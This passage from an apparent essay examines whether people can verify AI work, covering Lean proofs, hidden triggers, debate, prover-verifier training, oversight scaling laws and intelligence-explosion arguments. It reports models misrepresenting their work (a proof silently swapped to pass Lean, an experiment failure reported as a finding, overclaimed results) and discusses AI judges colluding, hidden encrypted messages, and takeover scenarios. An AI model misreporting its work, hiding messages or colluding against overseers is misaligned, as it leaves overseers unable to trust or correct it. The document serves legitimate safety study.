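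Someone would eventually notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function is known to have no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a short proof of it.

The statements in the Riemann archive are short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* uses Lean to prove what each of their clauses does. The main statement is that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number *s*, then *s* has real part ½. Two of its clauses exclude negative even numbers and the number 1.

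Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

Deleting the clause "*s* is not 1" changes nothing, because the value Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 happens not to be 0. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, a statement without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The first formal version lacked the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

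The statements about Dirichlet L-functions are even more sensitive to small changes in wording. One of them covers zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" makes it false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0.

These statements are short only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and experts have gone over those definitions. Other famous problems are much harder to state. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. AxiomMath's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who has checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right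 is that AxiomMath's system proved it. This is decent evidence because a wrong definition would probably have left out a group and made the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a statement is right if a wrong definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

People also describe correct formal proofs inaccurately. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper says it settles a problem open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six proof-checking kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

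These errors are easy to fix once someone notices them. But to notice them, a reader has to compare the words with the code, and will be tempted to skip that step after six programs have accepted the proof.

### The checked proof and the written proof

A theorem may also have a formal proof and a written proof that differ. *From Solvers to Research (2026)* reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's paper, a smooth flow pushed by a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean code took another 17 hours.

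Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that they do not match. They first illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, which says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which says that the expression equals

(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

This is wrong. At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. The correct version is

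(*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1),

which is never negative on that range because a square cannot be negative. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it wrote a correct proof using the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

ChatGPT's behavior was unsurprising. If the only test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it, replacing a wrong proof with a correct one is the easiest way to pass.

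In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, which measure how sharply it changes, using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the code uses two quantities and a different argument.

These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof reaches the conclusion with five extra derivatives, so the conclusion cannot depend on having only four. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct but explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is. They argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other.

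This matters more for comprehension than for certainty. People who want to know why a fluid can break down will read the paper, not the code. If a lemma in the paper is false, they may learn an explanation that does not work, or use the lemma in another problem and get a wrong result.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, including very contrived ones, so we can infer little from it about how hard an ordinary paper is to translate. Their two examples are better evidence that the problem arises in practice.

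### Does a proof need a reader?

Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1970s about the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. They listed well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that each arrangement is reducible, which means that if a map containing it needed five colors, some smaller map would need five as well. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colors, and therefore no map that needs five. The computation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could read through all of it.

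In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of proof when they accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through one and see that it was correct. For part of this proof, the only evidence was that a computer had run a program and printed a result, and whether the computer had worked properly was a question about engineering and physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must admit that some mathematical knowledge is partly empirical.

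Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later the proofs become too long for anyone to survey, and the Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon.

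The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that relying on experience was not new. A mathematician who does a long calculation on paper relies on memory, eyesight and the ink staying unchanged.

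Later events mostly support these replies. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-color theorem among those since proved formally. Readers no longer have to trust Appel and Haken's own programs, only a general-purpose checker that thousands of other proofs have tested. Human referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a formal proof, which took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. For very long arguments, reading may therefore give less certainty than a machine check.

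Trust in the checker is still empirical, as Tymoczko could object, but so is trust in a referee. His stronger point is in the story of Simon, where the Martians lose certainty and also stop learning from proofs, because "Simon says" teaches them nothing. Anyone can run a checker on a formal proof, which they can't do with Simon's word, but the check doesn't replace what people learn from following a proof.

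De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. By this standard, there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, although everyone soon had excellent reasons to believe the hypothesis. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", since a programmer can rely on the theorem whatever philosophers call the archive. But a mathematician who hoped to learn from the archive does lose something if it gives no insight.

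Nesterov points out that people already made this choice about programs. They count a neural network that recognizes cats as a program, even though nobody can say what in its calculations distinguishes a cat from a dog.

### Build it and measure it

Most AI outputs are not proofs, and people check them by trying them out. An engineer who cannot explain the pattern of metal on one of Kaushik Sengupta's wireless chips can still build the chip, feed it a signal and measure the output. This is often enough, because the reason an amplifier works matters little if it amplifies well in every condition where people will use it.

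Measuring a design's performance only shows how well it works under the conditions the engineer tried. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, worked less well in another part of the same chip. An engineer who understands a design can often predict which changes will harm it. Without that understanding, the engineer has to test each change or avoid making any.

Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose a device fails once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses. In general, showing with this much confidence that the failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* tests without a failure. For one failure in a million, that is 3 million tests, and they have to resemble real use. Running that many tests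 is feasible for a chip but not for a surgical procedure or a financial crisis plan.

People also have to know what to measure. In the late 1950s doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, and tests had correctly shown that it helped people sleep. But it also caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The manufacturer had not tested for this harm. People who understood how the drug acts on growing tissue would have known to look for it.

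Tests are weakest when a product behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate for the test conditions, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

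A better-hidden trigger could defeat that approach too. A chip might work normally unless it receives one particular 128-bit message. There are 2¹²⁸ possible messages of that length, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than 10²¹ years, on average, to find the right one. Someone who understood the chip could find the trigger by asking what each part was for, but that question may have no useful answer if the chip works only as a whole.

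For some programs, people can replace tests with a formal proof that the program does what its specification requires for every possible input. If the specification completely determines the output, the proof rules out rare failures and hidden triggers in that output. But someone still has to read the specification, just as someone has to read the statement of a theorem. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how much heat the computer's chip gives off.

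### Is the static just noise?

Sometimes people do not know what an output is supposed to do. In David Manheim's example, a superintelligent composer writes music that sounds like static. Gwern suggested testing whether other systems can predict or compress the music.

Suppose the music is a file of a million bits. By the counting argument about Kolmogorov complexity, a compression program chosen in advance has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of shortening a random file by more than 100 bits. Compressing the file by just over 0.01% is therefore overwhelming evidence that it is not noise.

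A similar test is to train an AI on the first half of the composer's work and have it guess each bit of the second half from the bits before it. If the work were random noise, the AI would be right about 50% of the time. If it guessed a million bits and got 51% right, it would have made 10,000 more correct guesses than expected. Chance typically produces a difference of about 500, so the listener could be almost certain that the static contained a pattern without hearing one.

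A failed test is much less informative, because the tester may not have found the right program. For example, ordinary compression programs cannot shorten the binary digits of pi, although a short program can generate all of them. Gwern's test should therefore use several systems that work in different ways, preferably including some as capable as the composer.

A successful test also doesn't show that the music is good, since even the hum of a refrigerator is very easy to predict. Manheim's listeners wanted to know whether they were hearing genius or gibberish, and gibberish can follow rules too. They could ask other AI systems to judge the piece, but then they would be relying on those systems' taste.

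The test also can't rule out a hidden message. Good encryption is designed to make a text look like random noise to anyone without the key. If the composer had encrypted instructions to another AI and played them as static, neither the compression programs nor the listeners would have detected them.

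## Can people judge AI work when no decisive test exists?

A proof checker or a laboratory measurement can settle whether some AI outputs are correct. For many others, the only decisive test takes decades, or people can run it only once and must live with the result. In these cases people have to judge the work another way, and most proposed methods use AI to help them.

### Tests that come too late

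Manheim named curing ageing and manipulating people as problems that a superintelligence might solve in ways people could not understand. Solutions to these problems would also be very hard to test.

Suppose an AI designs an anti-ageing drug that makes people healthier for 25 years and then gives one in 20 of them a fatal cancer. A ten-year trial would find none of these cancers, however many people took part. Enough testing will eventually expose a device that fails at random, but this drug's harm takes 25 years to appear. Something similar happened with DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties.

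Researchers can get an earlier answer by measuring something that changes sooner, such as chemical signs of ageing in the blood. This works only if the early sign predicts the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, but in a large trial, 7.7% of patients taking one of two such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. An AI that searched millions of molecules for an effect on blood chemistry could easily find one that improves blood test results without improving health.

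There would also be strong pressure to approve the drug early, because if it worked, hundreds of millions of people would die of age-related diseases during a 25-year trial.

Manipulation is even harder to test. Researchers can show two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and see which one changes more opinions. But if an AI steers a country's politics over several years through many small influences, nobody can rerun those years without it. The AI may also have influenced the people judging it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI, lists reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that people understand their own minds so poorly that they could see a superintelligence's whole strategy for manipulating them and still not know why it worked.

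### Is judging easier than doing?

Yudkowsky thinks the problem extends to any output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, which he calls a pivotal act. If people already knew how to do such a thing, they would not need the AI. Its plan must therefore use facts they don't know, including at least the fact that these actions lead to the result they want. People who lack those facts cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

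This argument doesn't show that people can't check what they don't already know. Someone who doesn't know the factors of a large number can still check them once an AI supplies them. People also never foresee everything a plan will do, even their own, and mostly need to rule out disasters. But saying that a plan won't cause a disaster is still a claim about all its possible consequences. MIRI's list adds that an AI's outputs take effect through a world that nobody fully understands, and that the AI might choose those outputs to deceive.

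Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, judging research is much easier than doing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that they would never have had. It is much easier for physicists to confirm that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena than it would have been to invent the theory. Customers can run programs on a new chip without being able to build one.

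Christiano thinks people can refuse AI work they find unconvincing and ask for a clearer version, so they don't need to check every possible output. Another AI can look for flaws they miss, and he thinks a valid criticism is usually easy to confirm.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that people get this impression from problems they chose because the answers were easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a program that eventually stops running is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. He also thinks reviewing a scientific paper seems easy only because reviewers can miss errors without serious consequences, and that almost nobody would feel qualified to review one if missing a single error meant a death sentence.

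Christiano responds to the computing example by saying that if he asked for a program that halts and could not tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back. This is a good answer when a simple solution exists, but it is less helpful if every effective cure for ageing is complicated, because people would then have to reject them all.

Wentworth also argues that experts are hard to judge because much of their skill lies in knowing what to ask. A customer can see that an app runs, but might not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy in some sense. He writes that if he adopted this one belief, most of his views about AI would match Christiano's.

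The two sides are partly talking about different things. Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing, while Wentworth worries that it may not be easy enough. If designing a system takes 10,000 hours and checking it takes 1,000, checking is ten times easier, but a reviewer with 100 hours still can't finish the check.

The dispute matters for AI safety research, which some people hope to hand over to AI. *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of this research are easier to evaluate than others. A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* is more pessimistic, arguing that people can ultimately measure progress in AI's abilities by objective signs such as revenue, but can judge alignment (whether an AI has the goals its developers intended) only by fallible human opinion. Developers can try again after a failed attempt to make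 AI more capable, but they might not get a second attempt at alignment.

### Three messages and 17 years

Computer security is a useful test of these arguments because a single working attack is enough to defeat a design. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two computers to prove their identities to each other over an insecure network. It relies on public keys. Anyone can lock a message with a bank's public key, but only the bank can unlock it.

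Leaving out how the parties obtain the keys, the protocol has three steps. Suppose a customer wants to talk to her bank:

1. She makes up a secret number and sends it with her name, locked with the bank's key.
2. The bank makes up a second secret number and sends both numbers back, locked with her key.
3. She returns the second number, locked with the bank's key.

Only the bank could have read the first number, and only the customer could have read the second, so each seems to have proved who they are.

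In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that this was wrong. His attack begins when the customer uses the protocol to talk to a dishonest shop. The shop unlocks her first message, locks it again with the bank's key and sends it to the bank. The bank thinks the customer is contacting it, and replies with both numbers locked with her key. The shop cannot read this reply, so it forwards the message to her. She assumes the shop wrote it and returns the second number locked with the shop's key. The shop can then send that number to the bank, which concludes that it is talking to her.

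Lowe fixed the flaw by having the bank include its own name in its reply. The customer, who expects the shop's name, would notice the difference and stop.

Christiano is right about this case in one respect, because people who could not have found the attack can follow it and see in a few minutes that it works. But experts missed it for 17 years, even though the protocol was short and famous. One published analysis used a formal logic and still missed it, apparently in part because the early analyses assumed that the participants were honest. As Wentworth would expect, the experts had not asked the right question, and their failure to find a flaw was much weaker evidence that the protocol was secure than it must have seemed.

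The case also weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the right tool made it fairly routine to answer a question that had defeated human experts. No reviewer had foreseen everything the three messages could do, but the next year Lowe showed that a program could find the attack by searching systematically through possible exchanges. The program found no attack on the repaired version in the cases it searched.

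Needham and Schroeder were not trying to hide anything, but an AI trying to get a flaw past reviewers could choose one they were unlikely to find. Christiano looked at entries in a contest for programs that seem innocent but do something harmful, and reports that even people without much expertise can recognize the trick once someone points it out. Wentworth replies that people would not notice a trick too hard to recognize, so the lack of known examples of such tricks proves little. Christiano suggests looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who thinks a program is insecure can show it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their reasons.

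This is a good way to settle whether a suspected flaw is real, but it does not show that there are no others. A developer can keep asking an AI for flaws and fixing the ones it reports. When the AI reports no more, that is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found and reported any that remained.

### Using AI to find the flaws

Scalable oversight methods help weaker judges evaluate the work of stronger systems. The simplest method is to have an AI criticize the work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in so much code. If a second model points to a possible bug, people only have to decide whether it is real.

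In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

A programmer may have a good answer to a criticism, and the critic may have a good reply. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debates in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The debaters earn rewards only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

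*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a debate can narrow a large question to a small one. One AI, the programmer, has written a long and complex change to a program. Another, the critic, claims that a particular function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer defends the function by going through the calculation step by step. The critic disputes a step that uses code from an outside library, claiming that this code doesn't behave as the programmer assumed. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now look up which version the company runs, and does not have to read the rest of the change.

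Debates can narrow a dispute quickly. If each exchange halves the disputed part of a calculation, 20 exchanges are enough to get from a million steps to one.

A judge who checks a written solution directly can handle the problems in NP, the class in which solutions are quick to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that a judge who hears a debate between perfect players can handle everything in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins many board games under perfect play. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find a mistake if there is one.

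The judge may understand very little after such a debate. In the library example, the judge knows the critic was right about one version number but could not explain the program.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. The dishonest debater could break a false claim into many plausible parts, at least one of which had to be false, and the honest debater could not tell which.

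Prime numbers illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly prove that a 400-digit product of two different large primes is not prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater splits those numbers into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, because one of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it.

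The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If they chose at random, they would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. After a wrong choice, the debate would continue inside a range that contains no factor, and the judge would correctly find nothing wrong. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, but can make the argument without knowing.

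In this example the honest debater could present the computer's proof that the number is not prime. The problem is more serious when the honest debater has no such proof, perhaps because their evidence is a trained sense that the argument cannot be right. An engineer who has worked on similar designs may be fairly sure that a new one will fail, but be unable to find the fault in 1,000 pages of calculations.

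In 2024, Brown-Cohen developed an earlier form of debate that avoids the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could judge. A programmer would then need to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. This would lose most of the advantage of debate, since nobody could narrow the question as they went.

In the newer method, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The critic, a second AI called the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to pick the false part. The prover must then identify a probability that is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

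The 1,000 ranges show why this helps. The estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which, so it gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range and insists that 99.9% is too low. It will be right 999 times in 1,000, but the estimate was only 0.1 percentage points too low in those cases. In the remaining case, the estimate was 99.9 points too high. On average, the prover gains

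0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

The prover could do better only if it knew something about where the factor is, so it can no longer win by creating confusion that it can't see through itself.

This protection comes at the expense of some honest provers. Suppose that all 1,000 parts of an argument are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. An estimator that gives each part a 99.9% chance is almost exactly right about each. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all the parts are true is

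0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The prover can object only that one of the probabilities is 0.1 points too low, an error too small to win with. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly affect the conclusion. For instance, a programmer could provide many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one would matter little.

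The method rejects a true claim if the only practical arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and think people should be suspicious anyway of arguments that depend on very precise combinations of imprecise claims. That suspicion seems sensible for a business plan or a medical recommendation. It would rule out most long mathematical proofs, but mathematicians can have a computer check those.

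If its assumptions hold, the method guarantees that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, without much more computing power than the prover. The result is theoretical, and it does not show that real AI systems would learn to play this way or that people would judge the final disagreements correctly.

The paper shows how hard it is to judge research. Its main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how that version defined stability. Three of the six authors found the error and were able to fix it because the claim was precise. A mistake in an informal argument about how AI systems will behave might have lasted longer.

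### Training a model to be easy to check

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's solutions easier to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model earned rewards for correct solutions when acting as the "helpful prover" and for incorrect ones when acting as the "sneaky prover", in both cases only if a much smaller model, the verifier, rated the solutions as likely to be correct. The researchers then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the process for several rounds.

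They compared this with training a model only to get the right answer. That produced the most accurate model, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with little time to check them made almost twice as many mistakes as with solutions from before this training. The model that had also learned to convince the verifier gained only about half as much accuracy, but people found its solutions easier to check. The training used only the small model as a judge, so it is encouraging that people benefited too.

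People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. The same process that taught a model to explain good solutions clearly also taught it to make bad ones look good. A developer would release only the helpful version, but would depend on having trained it to be honest as well as convincing. This was straightforward in the experiment because there was an answer key, but there is none for a problem like curing ageing.

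These models are now several generations old. Kirchner and colleagues gave up half of the accuracy gain, and that share may differ for newer models. But the trade-off could easily persist, because some problems have both a short, strange solution and a longer one that is easier to follow.

### How large a gap can a judge bridge?

Most experiments on debate have given the debaters more information than the judge, which is easier to arrange than a difference in ability. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped less reliably when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

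Khan's results are only modest evidence about superhuman AI. The judges had not read the story but could have understood it, which is very different from judging a design that would still baffle them after years of study.

Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT studied differences in ability more directly in 2025, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

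1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In chess, players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. If their ratings differ by 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is about 91% and the weaker player's is about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four oversight games, then estimated how often people could control a system 400 points above a model they trusted. The estimates allowed for intermediate steps, in which the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still.

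| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue for the true answer against a stronger opponent | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is hiding their role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a weakness hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a stronger opponent from winning a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

Success fell further when the gap was larger. Overseers also did much better when arguing for the truth than when searching for something that a stronger system had hidden. Lowe had to do a similar search with the three messages, although nobody had hidden the flaw on purpose.

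The percentages are only rough guides, because they come from curves fitted to short games between models from 2025 or earlier, and a real developer could combine several methods and investigate anything suspicious for weeks. But a developer overseeing a superhuman system may need to succeed thousands of times in a row. Even if an overseer caught 99.9% of dangerous outputs, the chance of catching 1,000 in a row would again be only 37%.

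Each intermediate step also adds a place where oversight can fail. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time. Shorter steps are more reliable, but the chain then needs more of them, so adding steps eventually stops helping.

### When the judge is an AI

Most proposals for scalable oversight eventually have AI do some of the judging, because people cannot read everything. Recent tests at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, suggest how well this might work. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees.

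*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the best models met 65% of these standards on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgment. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was supposed to test other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only this conclusion might well have believed it, because catching the mistake required understanding how the experiment worked.

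Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". Because the researchers could measure the gain, they did not have to rely on the models' own accounts. Such accounts are least reliable as evidence when there is nothing to check them against.

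A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer ones, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

An AI that judges its own work may also overrate it. People can detect this bias when they can tell which work is better. If an AI is superhuman at a task, there may be no better human work to compare with, and people may be unable to tell whether it prefers its own output because of bias or good judgment. Training could make this bias worse, because a model rewarded for work that a similar model likes will learn to produce more of whatever that model overrates.

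AI judges have other known biases, and some are easy to correct. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change. A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to remove. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more, so hiding the author's name may not be enough.

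Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, all three will miss a given flaw one time in 1,000. Three copies of one model might miss nearly the same 10%, so the second and third would add almost nothing. Models from different companies are probably better, but they have learned from much of the same text and may also miss some of the same flaws.

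When two reviewers are independent, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in a design, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer's 15 flaws are also 60% of all the flaws, there are 25 in total. Together the reviewers have found 23, so about two remain. Reviewers with the same blind spots would have a larger overlap, and the estimate would be too low.

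A developer can also plant flaws in some of the work and count how many an AI judge finds. This measures how careful the judge is without requiring anyone to understand all of the work. But people can plant only flaws that they, or an AI they trust, can think of, so a judge that catches all of them might still miss one that a more capable system invented.

These methods assume the judge is trying to find the flaws. MIRI's list warns that sufficiently advanced AI systems might cooperate against the people who set them against each other. A judge might approve a dangerous design in exchange for a share of whatever its designer gained. Yudkowsky imagines that the judge and designer would examine each other's code to confirm that the other would keep the bargain. Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other only while winning is worth more to it than what the other side can offer. Planted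 flaws would catch a judge that approves everything, but not one that can recognize which flaws the developer planted.

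## Would the loss of comprehension be sudden or gradual?

People will have a better chance of adapting if AI's work takes decades, rather than a month, to outgrow what they can understand or judge. David Manheim was thinking partly of this when he asked whether there are heights of creation that human minds cannot reach. He suggested that if there are, AI might take over in ways people cannot fathom. If there are not, he thought AI was much more likely to leave people without influence over events than to eliminate them almost instantly.

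### Does danger require incomprehensibility?

A takeover that nobody can understand could happen gradually. For example, a financial system could become impossible to follow over 50 years. An AI could take over in an incomprehensible way only if it had incomprehensible abilities in the right areas. A superhuman understanding of persuasion or viruses might help it seize a country, but composing brilliant music that sounds like static would not. Even an AI with the right abilities might use only hacking and bribery if those were enough.

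The idea that people would be fairly safe from sudden elimination if they could understand everything an AI did is harder to defend. One reply to Manheim was that you could perhaps explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the 16th century, but 16th-century Britain would still lose a war against the 21st-century United States. Britain would lose because it didn't have the bomb, even if its people could have learned how it worked.

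Hardly anyone in Hiroshima could have known what hit them on August 6, 1945. The bomb was within human comprehension, but this did not help its victims. The US government explained its general principles to the public in a report released six days later.

Manheim answered that an AI that makes 500 years of progress before anyone notices it is out of control must already be an incredibly strong superintelligence. That is true, but the gap could be much shorter, like the four years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the first Soviet atomic test.

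Others objected that teaching nuclear physics to people who were mostly illiterate would be much harder than it sounds. The difficulty depends on how much they have to learn. The basic idea is that splitting a uranium nucleus releases particles that split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, about 80 doublings are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, and they take around a millionth of a second. Anyone who knew the old puzzle about doubling grains of rice on a chessboard could follow this. But they would need a good part of the next four centuries of physics and chemistry to build a bomb, or to predict how the purity of the uranium would affect it.

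If anything, this makes the comparison more worrying. A technology that takes decades to teach is no less dangerous in the meantime, even if people could eventually understand it.

Manheim's inference is still partly right, because comprehension helps people see an attack coming. Investigators who find part of an ordinary plan can often work out the rest and stop it, but only if they are looking and have time. How suddenly people lose control therefore depends mostly on how large an advantage AI gains and how fast.

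### The case for a sudden loss

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good predicted that this process would leave human intelligence far behind.

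In Good's account, people first stop being the best designers of machines. They would presumably notice, since they would have built the first ultraintelligent machine themselves. After that, people would understand the designer of each new machine less well than the designer of the one before. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, which assumes that people could follow at least that explanation.

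The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that faster thinking would speed up progress. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to simulate outcomes much faster again and to create still more intelligent successors in even less time. On this view, people would first lose the ability to predict what will happen next. They would notice that things were changing, but perhaps too late to do much about it.

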